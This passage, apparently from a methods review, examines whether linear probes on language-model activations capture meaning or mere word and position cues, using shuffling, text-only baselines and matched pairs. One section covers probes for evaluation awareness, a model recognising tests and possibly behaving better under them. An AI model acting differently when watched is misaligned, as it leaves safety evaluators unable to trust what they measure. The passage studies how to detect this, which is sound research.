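On intact sentences, the order of the pairs by distance is the same in both models, so the similarity is 1 even though the distances differ. After shuffling, the first two pairs swap places in model B, and the similarity falls to 0.5.

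Wu and Khosla used 750 sentences of 18 to 35 words, which make about 281,000 sentence pairs. They averaged the similarity over pairs of models, and one model in each pair received the intact sentences.

| What the other model received | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The same intact sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases with the same meaning | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order, without punctuation | 0.22 |
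| Only the content words and negations, in random order | 0.21 |

If the models had fully recovered the meaning of the scrambled sentences, the similarity should have been about as high as for paraphrases. It was 0.22, half the value for paraphrases, which is evidence that the models recovered the meaning only partially at best. The sixteen models, which ranged from BERT to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, were all small by current standards.

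The similarity depends on every distance between sentences, whereas a probe needs only one direction in the activations. Shuffling the words could change most of those distances and still preserve the distinction that the probe decodes, so the similarity doesn't directly predict decoding accuracy.

High similarity doesn't prove shared understanding either. Similarity barely fell when one model received "The president advised the doctor" and the other received "The doctor advised the president". In another part of the study, similarity was still 0.31 when both models received the same lists of invented words.

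### What the layers can reveal

Wu and Khosla repeated the comparison at different depths. In the first layer, scrambled sentences aligned almost as well as intact ones, and better than paraphrases. Paraphrases overtook scrambled sentences within the early layers. They moved closer to the intact sentences with depth, while scrambled sentences fell further behind through the middle of the network. Early activations thus seem to reflect mainly which words are present. A paraphrase changes many of the words, so it aligns less well at first, but later layers increasingly reflect what it has in common with the original.

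This pattern suggests a way to choose between the two explanations when decoding survives shuffling. Experimenters can train probes on shuffled trials at every layer, each time using the average over the story's tokens:

| Explanation | Accuracy on shuffled trials at layer 0 | Accuracy at later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Already high | About the same |
| Recovery | Clearly lower | Rises as the model combines the words |

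Abdelwahab and colleagues decoded ambition with 87% accuracy at layer 0. Recovery cannot explain this result, because the model had not yet combined any words. If accuracy on shuffled versions of those texts reached 90% in a later layer, recovery could account for at most a few points. If accuracy instead started at 55% at layer 0 and rose to 75% later, single words would be a poor explanation of the 75%, at least for a linear probe.

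This test doesn't work for probes that use only the question tokens, as in the false-belief experiment. Their accuracy at layer 0 is at chance whichever explanation is right, and a rise in later layers may mean only that attention has carried information about a keyword to those tokens.

A rise in accuracy in the later layers can be misleading even when the probe uses the whole story. Rizwan and colleagues found that individual words are hardest to decode around the middle of a model, so the accuracy of a probe that relies on a keyword could dip and rise again even if the later layers encoded meaning no better. Performance on many of their tests of meaning also dipped in the middle layers, so the layers did not simply switch from encoding words to encoding meaning.

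Shared words still caused errors in the upper layers, even in models trained specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together. These models distinguished sentences about different objects, but were less reliable when only a colour, a size or the roles of subject and object changed.

Even a genuine rise in decoding accuracy shows only that the model combined words. For example, it may have learned that "chef" often occurs with "chopped" in sentences about cooking, without representing who chopped what.

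### Conditions that depend on vocabulary

For some conditions, shuffling probably wouldn't lower accuracy at all. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained linear classifiers to distinguish ordinary language from simple arithmetic in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The language trials were texts in five languages and questions such as "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?" The arithmetic trials were equations such as "3*1-2=?", some of them spelled out in words. The classifiers used the activations at the last token and were 100% accurate at every layer after the embeddings.

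An instruction to answer in numbers only came before every equation but not before the ordinary texts, and this difference alone could have let the classifiers tell the two apart. But the classifiers also separated the equations from the questions about numbers, which had the same instruction.

Kisako and colleagues also shuffled the words of the English texts and plotted the activations of Gemma-2-9B in two dimensions. The activations for the shuffled and grammatical texts lay close together, far from those for arithmetic. Shuffling a sentence about the weather leaves its vocabulary unchanged, and none of that vocabulary appears in an equation, so a probe that distinguishes language from arithmetic should still work.

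The same plots show the shuffled and grammatical texts gradually separating with depth, so the activations do reflect the disorder. How much shuffling appears to matter therefore depends on which conditions are compared. It has little effect on the contrast between language and arithmetic, but it is all that distinguishes the grammatical text from the ungrammatical. Two-dimensional plots can also hide differences, because they show only the two directions in which the activations vary most.

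Which language a text is in is a similar condition. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for units that respond mainly to one language, where a unit is a single activation or a feature computed from several activations. They identified these units once with normal text and once with shuffled text, and measured the overlap:

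overlap = units found both times / units found at least once

In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and somewhat lower for several languages in the Latin alphabet. Converting text from another script to the Latin alphabet had a much larger effect than shuffling, although the sentences stayed the same. The overlap between the original and converted text was typically below 0.3. Many of the units stayed the same after shuffling because they depended largely on the written form of the words, which shuffling preserves.

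### How well models restore shuffled text

The recovery explanation is more plausible if the model can put a jumbled sentence back in order. *Language Re-generation*, the most direct test of this in English, used small GPT-2 models trained only on artificially disordered text before learning the task. The models exactly restored about 23% of fully shuffled spoken sentences, which averaged about 12 words, but almost none of the sentences from books, which averaged about 47.

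On the long sentences, the models produced a different sentence from the original, but one that still kept related words about as close together as normal English does. A model given a shuffled story may likewise piece together a coherent story in which the wrong character misses the move.

Sentences are hard to use in such tests because the same words often allow several good orders. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this by using fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each of which has only one accepted order. They scrambled 3,543 expressions in all 23 possible ways and asked twelve models to restore the original and explain its meaning. The best model restored 31% when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning first. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason first raised its rate from 20% to 62%. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%,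 depending on the script.

The models often explained an expression correctly even when they failed to restore its order. Since a model can recover the meaning without the order, poor restoration doesn't rule out the recovery explanation. The score without reasoning is the closer comparison for a probe, because a probe uses activations from a single pass over the text, before the model writes anything. But four-character idioms are much shorter than a story, and a model may have memorized them.

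Models can also recover words whose letters have been separated or scrambled. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) split the input into single characters and found that the activations still came to encode between 51% and 97% of the normal word tokens, depending on the model and the data set. Wei and colleagues scrambled the inner letters of long words, as in "relatinioshp" for "relationship". In Llama models, the activations for lightly scrambled words became almost the same as those for the correct spelling by the last layer. Removing the rest of the sentence made little difference, so the models relied on the letters of the word itself. Working out who did what in a shuffled story is a different task because the clues are spread over many words.

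No comparable test of whole sentences seems to exist for the strongest models of late 2026. If they restore shuffled text better than the models in these studies, high decoding accuracy after shuffling will be even harder to interpret. Experimenters can at least test the probed model with questions about the shuffled stories. The models in the 2023 false-belief experiment answered only 55% of such questions correctly, which suggests that they recovered little of the original stories. If a model answered 90% correctly, both explanations would remain possible.

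## How much the text alone gives away

Before running any model, experimenters can train a classifier on the texts and see how well it identifies the condition. Suppose a classifier that uses only word counts is right in 95% of held-out trials. A probe could then also reach 95% without the model understanding the text. If word counts do no better than guessing, a probe with 95% accuracy must be using information that they don't provide.

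### Classifiers that never see the model

The simplest text classifiers each test for one kind of surface cue.

| Classifier | Input | Example of a cue it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Length-only | Number of words or tokens | False-belief stories have an extra sentence |
| Position-only | Where a passage stands in a longer text | Calculations come late in a solution |
| Bag-of-words | Count of each word | "sleeps" occurs in only one condition |
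| N-gram | Counts of short sequences of words or letters | "wasn't looking" occurs in only one condition |

Most experimenters use logistic regression here too, so that the text classifier differs from the probe only in its input. For a bag-of-words classifier, the sum inside σ is

v_1 c_1 + v_2 c_2 + … + b

where c_i is how often the i-th word of the vocabulary occurs in the trial and v_i is its weight. Each weight belongs to one word, so the experimenters can see which words give the condition away. Many of them replace the raw counts with TF-IDF values, which shrink the counts of words that occur in most texts. Standard TF-IDF software also scales every text's values to the same overall size. That removes much of the information about length, which is a good reason to run a length-only classifier separately.

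### A probe on the embedding layer

A probe on averaged embeddings is halfway between a text classifier and an ordinary probe. It uses numbers that the model learned in training, but the model has not yet combined any words. Assume for simplicity that every word is one token. If word i has the embedding e_i and occurs c_i times in a text of n words, the probe's sum is

w · (c_1 e_1 + c_2 e_2 + …) / n + b = (w · e_1) c_1/n + (w · e_2) c_2/n + … + b

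A linear probe on the averaged word embeddings is a bag-of-words classifier in which word i has the weight w · e_i, so words with similar embeddings get similar weights. After training on stories with "unaware", the probe may also respond to "oblivious", while an ordinary bag-of-words classifier ignores words it never saw in training. The embedding layer is therefore the harder baseline to beat when the test trials use new wording. The embeddings have to be averaged over the whole text, because a read-out token that is the same in every trial has the same embedding in every trial and can't distinguish the conditions.

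Beating this baseline shows that context helps to predict the label, but not that the model's knowledge of language was necessary. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, predicted how strongly audiobook readers had stressed each word, on a three-step scale. A linear probe on the language model Qwen3.8 27B was 66.7% accurate, against 62.9% for the same kind of probe on its embedding layer. But a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, reached 66.6% using a fixed random vector for each word and no language model. That network was more flexible than a linear probe, and the same type of network reached 68.0% on the activations of the best language model. The language model therefore did improve accuracy, but by much less than the comparison with the embedding layer suggests.

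### Steps for a fair comparison

A text classifier and a probe are comparable only if they face the same task:

1. Decide what must be new in the test set, such as the scenario or the wording. Split the trials accordingly and use the same split for both classifiers.
2. Give the text classifier every part of the input that could have influenced the read-out tokens.
3. Train both on the same labels. Choose the probe's layer and other settings on separate validation trials, not on the test set.
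4. Score both with the same metric, and estimate the uncertainty of the difference between them.

The way the stories are split into training and test sets can greatly change the text classifier's score. Suppose the false-belief stories use eight expressions, including "unaware", "wasn't looking" and "behind her back". With a random split, all eight occur in both sets, so word counts may identify the condition every time. If the experimenters instead withhold one expression at a time from training and test on it, the classifier has learned no weight for those words, and its accuracy may drop to chance. The random split shows that vocabulary marks the condition in these stories, while withholding expressions shows whether a classifier can apply what it learned to new vocabulary. The probe has to pass this second test too.

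Yu and colleagues used probes to decode intention and four other attributes of a character's behaviour from model activations, and they also trained a TF-IDF classifier on the scenario texts. In three of their five models, the probes beat the classifier at most layers. However, the models had written out their reasoning before the point at which the researchers read the activations, so the activations could reflect that reasoning as well as the scenario. A classifier that also saw the written reasoning might have matched the probes.

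*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that nobody who sees only the text should be able to tell the two groups apart better than chance. Braun uses probes to look for signs that a model saw certain test questions during training. This requirement can be met there because the same question could have been in the training data or not. It can't be met with false-belief stories, because anyone who reads the story can tell which condition it belongs to. For those stories, experimenters can only require that simple classifiers fail to tell the conditions apart.

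The fourth step matters because any estimate of how much the surface accounts for is uncertain, and subtracting it adds that uncertainty to the result. When Braun re-estimated such a correction on new random splits, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the scores from permuted labels. Including this uncertainty raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

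### Measuring what the activations add

The obvious way to compare a probe with a baseline is to subtract one score from the other:

performance(h) − performance(B)

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can mislead when the activations and the baseline's input, such as word counts, contain different information about the condition. Suppose two conditions are equally likely, and the words settle which one applies in 90% of trials, while the activations reveal it only in the other 10%. If the baseline and the probe guess on their remaining trials, the baseline scores 90% + 5% = 95% and the probe scores 10% + 45% = 55%. The difference of −40 points makes the activations look worthless, although they reveal the condition in every trial where the words don't.

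Conditional probing gives the baseline's input to both classifiers:

performance([B; h]) − performance([B; 0])

The brackets mean the two lists of numbers are joined end to end, and the zeros replace the missing activations. In the example, words and activations together score 100% and words alone score 95%, so the activations add 5 percentage points.

Hewitt and colleagues connect this to usable information, which limits the kind of classifier that may extract it. Let H_V(C | B) be the lowest average prediction error, measured in bits, that a chosen family of classifiers can reach on the condition C when it sees B. With linear classifiers as the family, conditional probing estimates

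I_V(h → C | B) = H_V(C | B) − H_V(C | B, h)

Processing a text can't increase ordinary mutual information, as Pimentel and colleagues stressed, but it can increase usable information by turning a pattern that no linear classifier could use into one that a linear classifier can use. Usable information measures how easy the information is to extract.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks left open how much of the advantage of ELMo's first layer in decoding parts of speech comes from individual words being easier to identify there. Conditional probing also helped answer this question. Subtracting the embedding baseline left 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the difference between the layers disappeared. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that the embeddings lacked also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction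 had suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings did not change the pattern.

The added value of activations can be negative in practice, even though extra information can't make the best possible prediction worse, because thousands of activations give a classifier many more ways to fit chance patterns in a small training set.

### A test set that word counts can solve

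Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaved better during tests would make safety evaluations unreliable, so several groups have looked for signs of this recognition in activations. They average the activations for prompts that announce an evaluation, then subtract the average for prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference is a direction in activation space. They then check how well this direction separates the activations for a different set of test items. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines both the test items and the directions.

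The standard test set contains 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024). The "testing" items are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" items are real user requests. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier with 725 features on four fifths of the items at a time and tested it on the rest, which gave an AUROC of 0.993. Text length alone gave 0.595, and classifiers trained on permuted labels averaged 0.515. Words such as "choice", "choices" and "would" pointed to testing, and "write", "message" and "me" to deployment. The two classes therefore differ in format and origin as well as in whether the text is a test.

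As Noël notes, the comparison between text and probe is unequal because the bag-of-words classifier learned from labelled items in the same test set, while the directions came from other prompts. The classifier's 0.993 shows only that the surface features of these items are enough to separate them. A direction that correlates with a multiple-choice format can therefore score well even if it has nothing to do with evaluation.

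To find out how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël used the 204 prompt pairs behind directions that Manek had published in 2026. If a_i and b_i are the average activations for the two prompts in pair i, the control direction is

d = (1/n) × Σ s_i (a_i − b_i)

where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random. This is a form of label permutation: it keeps the prompts and the procedure but removes the consistent difference between evaluation and ordinary use. The published score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

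Across four models and two prompt formats, the control directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the controls averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. For the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score of 0.211 was clearly above the control average of 0.148 in one format but only marginally above the average of 0.206 in the other. No model's score exceeded its controls by two standard deviations in both formats. Manek's published code doesn't record which format produced the results.

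It may seem odd that a meaningless direction scores so far above zero. Part of the reason is the procedure, which takes the best of many layers and counts a reversed ranking as a success. The other part is the test set. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes and let T be the total variance of the activations, summed over all dimensions. Along a random direction, the expected squared distance between the classes, in standard deviations, is roughly

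d² ≈ ‖δ‖² / T, which gives AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

If δ is large, even a random direction picks up some of it. Noël used this approximation to calculate an average AUROC of 0.570 in a single layer, and measured 0.599.

The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Noël repeated the checks on a common test set for refusal, which contrasts harmful with harmless instructions. Word counts again had an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799. The real direction beat its controls by two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept. For refusal, however, the real directions had an AUROC close to 1, which left little room for a margin.

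### A trend that follows the prompt

Researchers have also used these scores to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the score rises with model size, but Manek's results suggested the opposite. Noël produced both a rise and a fall by changing only the prompts that define the direction. The study paired each of six descriptions of an evaluation with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, and placed all 36 pairs around the same tasks. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for one evaluation prompt paired with three of the ordinary-use prompts.

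| Prompt for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in the middle of a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlation was positive in 21 of the 36 combinations and negative in 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. Correlations over four models are noisy, but noise from the choice of test items can't explain most of this variation. When Noël measured the trends separately on two halves of the items, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.874 after adjustment for the smaller samples. Positive and negative correlations also both occurred across six Qwen3 models and across four OLMo-2 models.

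The directions also depended heavily on the prompts' wording. Two directions built from the same prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. With different prompts, the similarity was only 0.37.

Noël expresses the consequence for comparisons between models as a reliability coefficient:

reliability = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, P and I measure how much the differences between models change with the prompts and with the test items, and R is the remaining variance. The numbers of prompt combinations and item samples are k and n. With one of each, reliability was 0.018, where researchers usually want 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. If the models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine prompt combinations would be enough to reach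 0.80.

These figures come mainly from four small models of one family, and the size of the effect varied between families. In a partial check of one published claim, Noël subtracted the part of the score that comes from picking the best layer, and the correlation reported by Chaudhary and colleagues fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. The stronger check with meaningless directions has not been done, because it would require running all 15 of their models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

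### New wordings and misleading wordings

In other experiments, the probe does clearly better than the text alone. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, decoded whether people who show a model something they have made want recognition or criticism. The 120 messages came in pairs. Both messages in a pair ended with the same words, for example that the birdhouse works now, but one opened with a phrase like "I'm proud of this one" and the other with a phrase like "Be blunt". Each wish had eight phrasings, and Kwon trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on the eighth.

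Under these conditions, a bag-of-words classifier was right 48% of the time. Probes on Qwen2.5-3B, which read the activations just before the model's reply, reached 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. Kwon also ran an easier version with distinctive openings and no held-out phrasings, in which the probe reached 100% at layer 6. Information about the words therefore reaches the position the probes read in the early layers, and information that generalises to new phrasings seems to develop in later ones.

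The 120 messages contain only 16 phrasings. In the worst case, messages with the same phrasing are either all decoded correctly or all decoded incorrectly, and the standard error near chance is √(0.25 / 16), or 12.5 points. The 74% at layer 6 would then be 1.9 standard errors above chance, and the 100% at layer 24 would be 4 standard errors above, so only the layer 24 result is secure.

The 48% is also fairly easy to beat. Word counts don't capture the similarity between "flaws" in one phrasing and "critique" in another, but even a model's embeddings probably do. A probe might therefore have learned only that one group of messages contains words related to criticism. Training a classifier on averaged embeddings and testing it on the same held-out phrasings would check this.

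Only one group had contained an explicit request, which the probes could have used as a shortcut, so Kwon had the other group ask for praise. Probe accuracy then peaked between 96% and 100% in four models, but accuracy from word counts rose to 69%. In a third version, the context only implied the wish, with a birthday present suggesting recognition and a portfolio piece suggesting criticism. The probes still did better, at 87% to 95% against 65% for word counts, although word counts were more accurate in both of these versions than in the first.

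*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested probes on requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. The probes predicted whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change anything in the world. One misleading request quotes the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The report's title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is already in the request.

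All classifiers learned from the same 1,600 requests. One of them used E5, a separate neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning. The table shows how often each method got all three labels right. Random guessing would do so 12.5% of the time.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| N-gram | 86.0% | 35.9% |
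| E5 | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |

Three other models gave similar results. E5 can recognise synonyms, so the probe's advantage is harder to attribute to related vocabulary than in the experiment on recognition and criticism. But the probe also lost more than 30 points on the misleading requests, which suggests it relied partly on the same cues. Its 22-point margin comes from requests written to mislead, and on ordinary requests it beat the best text classifier by only 8 points. Choo and colleagues add that language models wrote and screened these requests, so stylistic shortcuts may remain.

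### Position and surrounding text

When the trials are passages from a longer text, position can be as strong a cue as vocabulary. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) decoded what a model was doing at each step of a written solution to a mathematics or science problem, such as recalling a formula, calculating or stating the final answer. Position alone gave an average AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, since final answers come last. For Qwen3-8B, the better of two word-count classifiers reached 0.849 and the probe reached 0.937. Across the three models, the probes beat the word counts by 0.041 to 0.097.

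Jeong and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-8B probe on passages that contained words typical of a different step, and its AUROC was still 0.919. When they compared only passages from similar positions, the AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973.

Some of the gain may come from text outside the passage. When the researchers prevented the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the token's activations matched the correct step less well. The activations evidently draw on the preceding text, so a word-count classifier limited to the passage itself would have less information. GPT-5 also assigned the labels from the written text, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in only 64 of 84 cases.

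*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) studied models that complete tasks by calling external programs. One call may look up a customer's number, and a later one may use it to find an order. A probe predicted from the activations at two calls whether the second depended on the first. On 1,129 pairs of calls by Qwen3-32B, its AUROC was 0.869. A classifier given only the positions of the two calls and the total number of calls reached 0.792.

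Using conditional probing, the researchers found that adding activations to position raised the AUROC by 0.0775, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.032 to 0.127. The gain was smaller over better baselines. A baseline that used program names as well as position reached 0.823, and the activations added 0.041. A classifier that also measured how much text the calls shared reached 0.830. When Sun and Kazakov used activations from an untrained copy of the model, adding them to position lowered the AUROC by 0.053.

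The embedding layer scored 0.205 in this experiment. Sun and Kazakov reverse the ranking, which changes the score to 0.795, and conclude that the embeddings already contain information about the dependencies. But they decided to reverse it after seeing the result on held-out pairs, so 0.795 isn't a baseline the probe would have achieved by itself.

### Phrase cues can pass both controls

A probe that beats a bag-of-words classifier may still rely on a phrase. The following two sentences contain exactly the same words:

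- False belief: "Mia was not looking when Leo, who was humming, moved the ball."
- True belief: "Mia was looking when Leo, who was not humming, moved the ball."

On a set of such pairs, a classifier that uses only word counts can't score above 50%, but a probe that only detects whether "not" comes directly before "looking" scores 100%. Like the earlier phrase probe, it falls to about 50% after shuffling, so it passes both controls without representing what Mia saw. An n-gram classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words would reveal the cue.

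Longer sequences give a text classifier more cues, but each cue is rarer. An n-gram classifier may not learn a phrase that occurs only twice in the training set, while a probe can benefit from what the model learned about similar phrases in pretraining. Sentence embeddings such as E5 reduce this disadvantage, but they also capture meaning, so a baseline that uses them no longer tests for surface cues alone. If E5 matched a probe, both might have decoded the meaning.

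No probe can beat the best possible text classifier, because the text determines the activations. Sun and Kazakov, for example, counted one call as dependent on another if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier output reappeared in the later request. A short program that applies this rule to the text would have an AUROC of 1. Their probe's AUROC of 0.869 beats several text classifiers, but what that shows depends on which cues those classifiers could use.

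### When the text does as well as the probe

A model may represent the condition even if a probe fails to beat the word counts. The sentences in which "sleeps" always marked a false belief don't show whether it does, and conditional probing can't show this either. When the baseline B completely determines the condition, H_V(C | B) is zero, so the activations can't add anything, whatever they contain.

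The experiments on tool calls show the same effect in less extreme form. For dependencies that run through an intermediate call, the probe's gain over position was 0.161 on a benchmark where position alone had an AUROC of 0.805. The gain was 0.060 on a second benchmark, where position reached 0.872, and it disappeared on TaskBench, where position reached 0.891. The models may represent dependencies equally well in all three cases, since the order of the calls on TaskBench already gives most of the answer and leaves the probe little to add.

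Noël similarly limits the conclusions about evaluation awareness to how researchers measure it, and leaves open whether models recognise tests. A bag-of-words classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.993 on these 400 items, so they can hardly separate a model that recognises evaluations from one that recognises multiple-choice questions.

Adding more items of the same kind would help only slowly. If word counts classify 97% of 400 trials correctly, a probe can improve on them only in the remaining 12, and an accuracy measured on 12 trials has a standard error of about 14 percentage points near chance. The 220 misleading requests that Choo and colleagues used are more informative because their wording deliberately suggests the wrong label.

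## Changing the wording and the condition separately

Shuffling makes a text hard to read, so a fall in decoding accuracy may come from lost meaning, broken phrases or the strangeness of the input. Experimenters can instead edit the trials in ways that keep them readable. They can keep the words and change who does what, combine every condition with every format, or remove the words that give the condition away. These edits have their own problems, mostly because it is hard to change only one thing about a text.

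### The same words with a different meaning

"The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" contain the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier can't tell them apart. In 2022, Papadimitriou and colleagues used pairs like this to test whether their probes for subject and object in BERT and GPT-2 relied on more than vocabulary. Both models are tiny by current standards, but the design is still useful.

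Each layer had its own probe, trained on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. The probes classified typical nouns accurately from layer 0 onwards. For atypical nouns, such as "onion" as a subject, accuracy rose gradually over the first half of the network. The start of that rise is weak evidence that context had an effect, because atypical nouns were defined as those whose context-free embedding is classified as the wrong role. Accuracy on the embeddings was therefore 0% by definition, and any random difference between probes would increase it. Only accuracy clearly above 50% shows that context has outweighed the word itself.

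The probes on the higher layers also worked on sentences in which a program had swapped the subject and object, despite being trained only on the original order.

This result is more convincing for BERT than for GPT-2. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so its activations at "onion" can draw on the same words in both versions. GPT-2 works from left to right, so at "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef" it has processed only the first two words, but in the original sentence it has also processed "chef" and "chopped". A probe on GPT-2 could therefore recognise objects just by detecting that a verb has already occurred.

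A probe might also use a noun's rough position, since English subjects usually come before objects. The mild shuffle described earlier tested this by moving no word more than two places, and the probe's accuracy on atypical nouns fell close to chance. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that rough position is not enough. But in short clauses, even this shuffle can reverse the two nouns, as when "The chef chopped the onion" becomes "The chopped onion chef the". Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from losing their order.

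Swapped sentences, such as the program's "A hand raises her girl", are also rare in real text. The probes succeeded anyway, so the strangeness of these sentences doesn't weaken the result. If the probes had failed, it would have been unclear whether the models ignored word order or processed strange sentences badly.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided strange sentences by choosing events that are plausible either way round, such as "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer". They tested BERT, GPT-2 and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In all four, the activations for a sentence were more similar to those for its swapped version than to those for a passive sentence with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer"). People instead rated the sentences with the same meaning as more similar.

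Overall similarity could miss a distinction that only a few activations encode. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences agree on who did what. With simple active and passive sentences, a classifier could have judged the meaning to be the same whenever the nouns came in opposite orders and only one sentence contained "by". To prevent this, they wrote 1,200 sentences with twelve structures, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained the classifiers on ten structures and tested them on the other two.

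Accuracy was mostly below 60%. In the best layer, which was in GPT-2, it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the held-out structures. A classifier that used the attention weights of a single head in BERT, which determine how strongly each word draws on the others, reached 79%. This head was the best of 144, but the classifier's accuracy hardly changed with the number of grammatical differences between the sentences.

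The low accuracy on the activations may partly result from the test, because the classifiers received the difference between the activations for two sentences. Suppose a model encodes the person acting as +1 if it is the man and −1 if it is the woman. Two sentences with the same roles then differ by 0, and two with opposite roles differ by +2 or −2. A linear classifier has only one cut-off, so it can't put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. A probe that predicts who acts in a single sentence would not have this problem.

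### What a matched pair rules out

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives a short proof of why matched pairs are useful. Suppose two trials have opposite labels, and a classifier receives only information that the two trials share. It has to give the same answer for both, so it is right about exactly one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help. If the classifier answers "false belief" with probability q, its expected accuracy on the pair is

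½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

Accuracy reliably above 50% must therefore come from something that differs between the trials, but the proof does not show which difference. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives a probe for evaluation awareness from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests an evaluation or ordinary use. According to the paper, this makes it unlikely that the probe captures unrelated features. That is reasonable for style, length and topic, but an explicit reference to a benchmark is itself a lexical cue, which the matching does not remove.

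Experimenters sometimes count a pair as correct only if the probe gets both trials right. One might expect a score of 25% by chance, but the chance level depends on how the two guesses are related:

| How an uninformed probe guesses | Accuracy per trial | Both trials right |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for both trials | 50% | 0% |
| Independent guesses, each answer equally likely | 50% | 25% |
| Opposite answers for the two trials | 50% | 50% |

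A probe can give opposite answers to the two members of a pair without any relevant information, for instance by responding to an irrelevant detail that differs between them. Sion had planned a threshold of 25%, but dropped it after simulations and compared per-trial accuracy with 50% instead.

The experiment tested whether Gemma-4-31B represents the path it does not take. The prompts described small networks of paths, and the model chose between two first moves. In the first plan, the probe was to decode where the rejected path ended. In all 300 networks checked, this was the place with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could have found the answer by comparing numbers. In a later version, a probe could find the answer by elimination, because identifying the place on the chosen path could settle which place was on the other.

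Sion then built pairs of networks in which the correct answer changed but the model's choice and the probe's information about the candidate places were identical. Accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly above chance (p = 0.18). Another probe might still find the information, so Sion does not conclude that the model lacks it.

### Crossing condition with format

A probe for evaluation awareness may be detecting the layout of test questions. Noël's finding that word counts almost perfectly separate a standard test set shows how likely this is. A crossed design separates the two by including tests that look like ordinary messages and ordinary messages that look like tests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a design for Llama-3.1-8B:

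| | Benchmark format | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from three standard benchmarks | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue understanding |
| Ordinary use | Real user requests, rewritten as benchmark questions | Real user requests |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, while the user requests had a median of 113. Devbunova therefore divided the questions into 30 length ranges and drew as many requests as questions from each range, which left 1,076 texts in each group.

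One probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the original requests, as in most earlier work, and another on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a text as an evaluation, based on its layer 24 activations at the last token.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
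| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The crossed design makes it possible to calculate separate effects for condition and format. The effect of condition is the average difference between evaluation and ordinary use within each format. For the first probe it is

½ × [(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] ≈ 2 points

The effect of format is the average difference between benchmark format and free-form text within each condition:

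½ × [(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] ≈ 97 points

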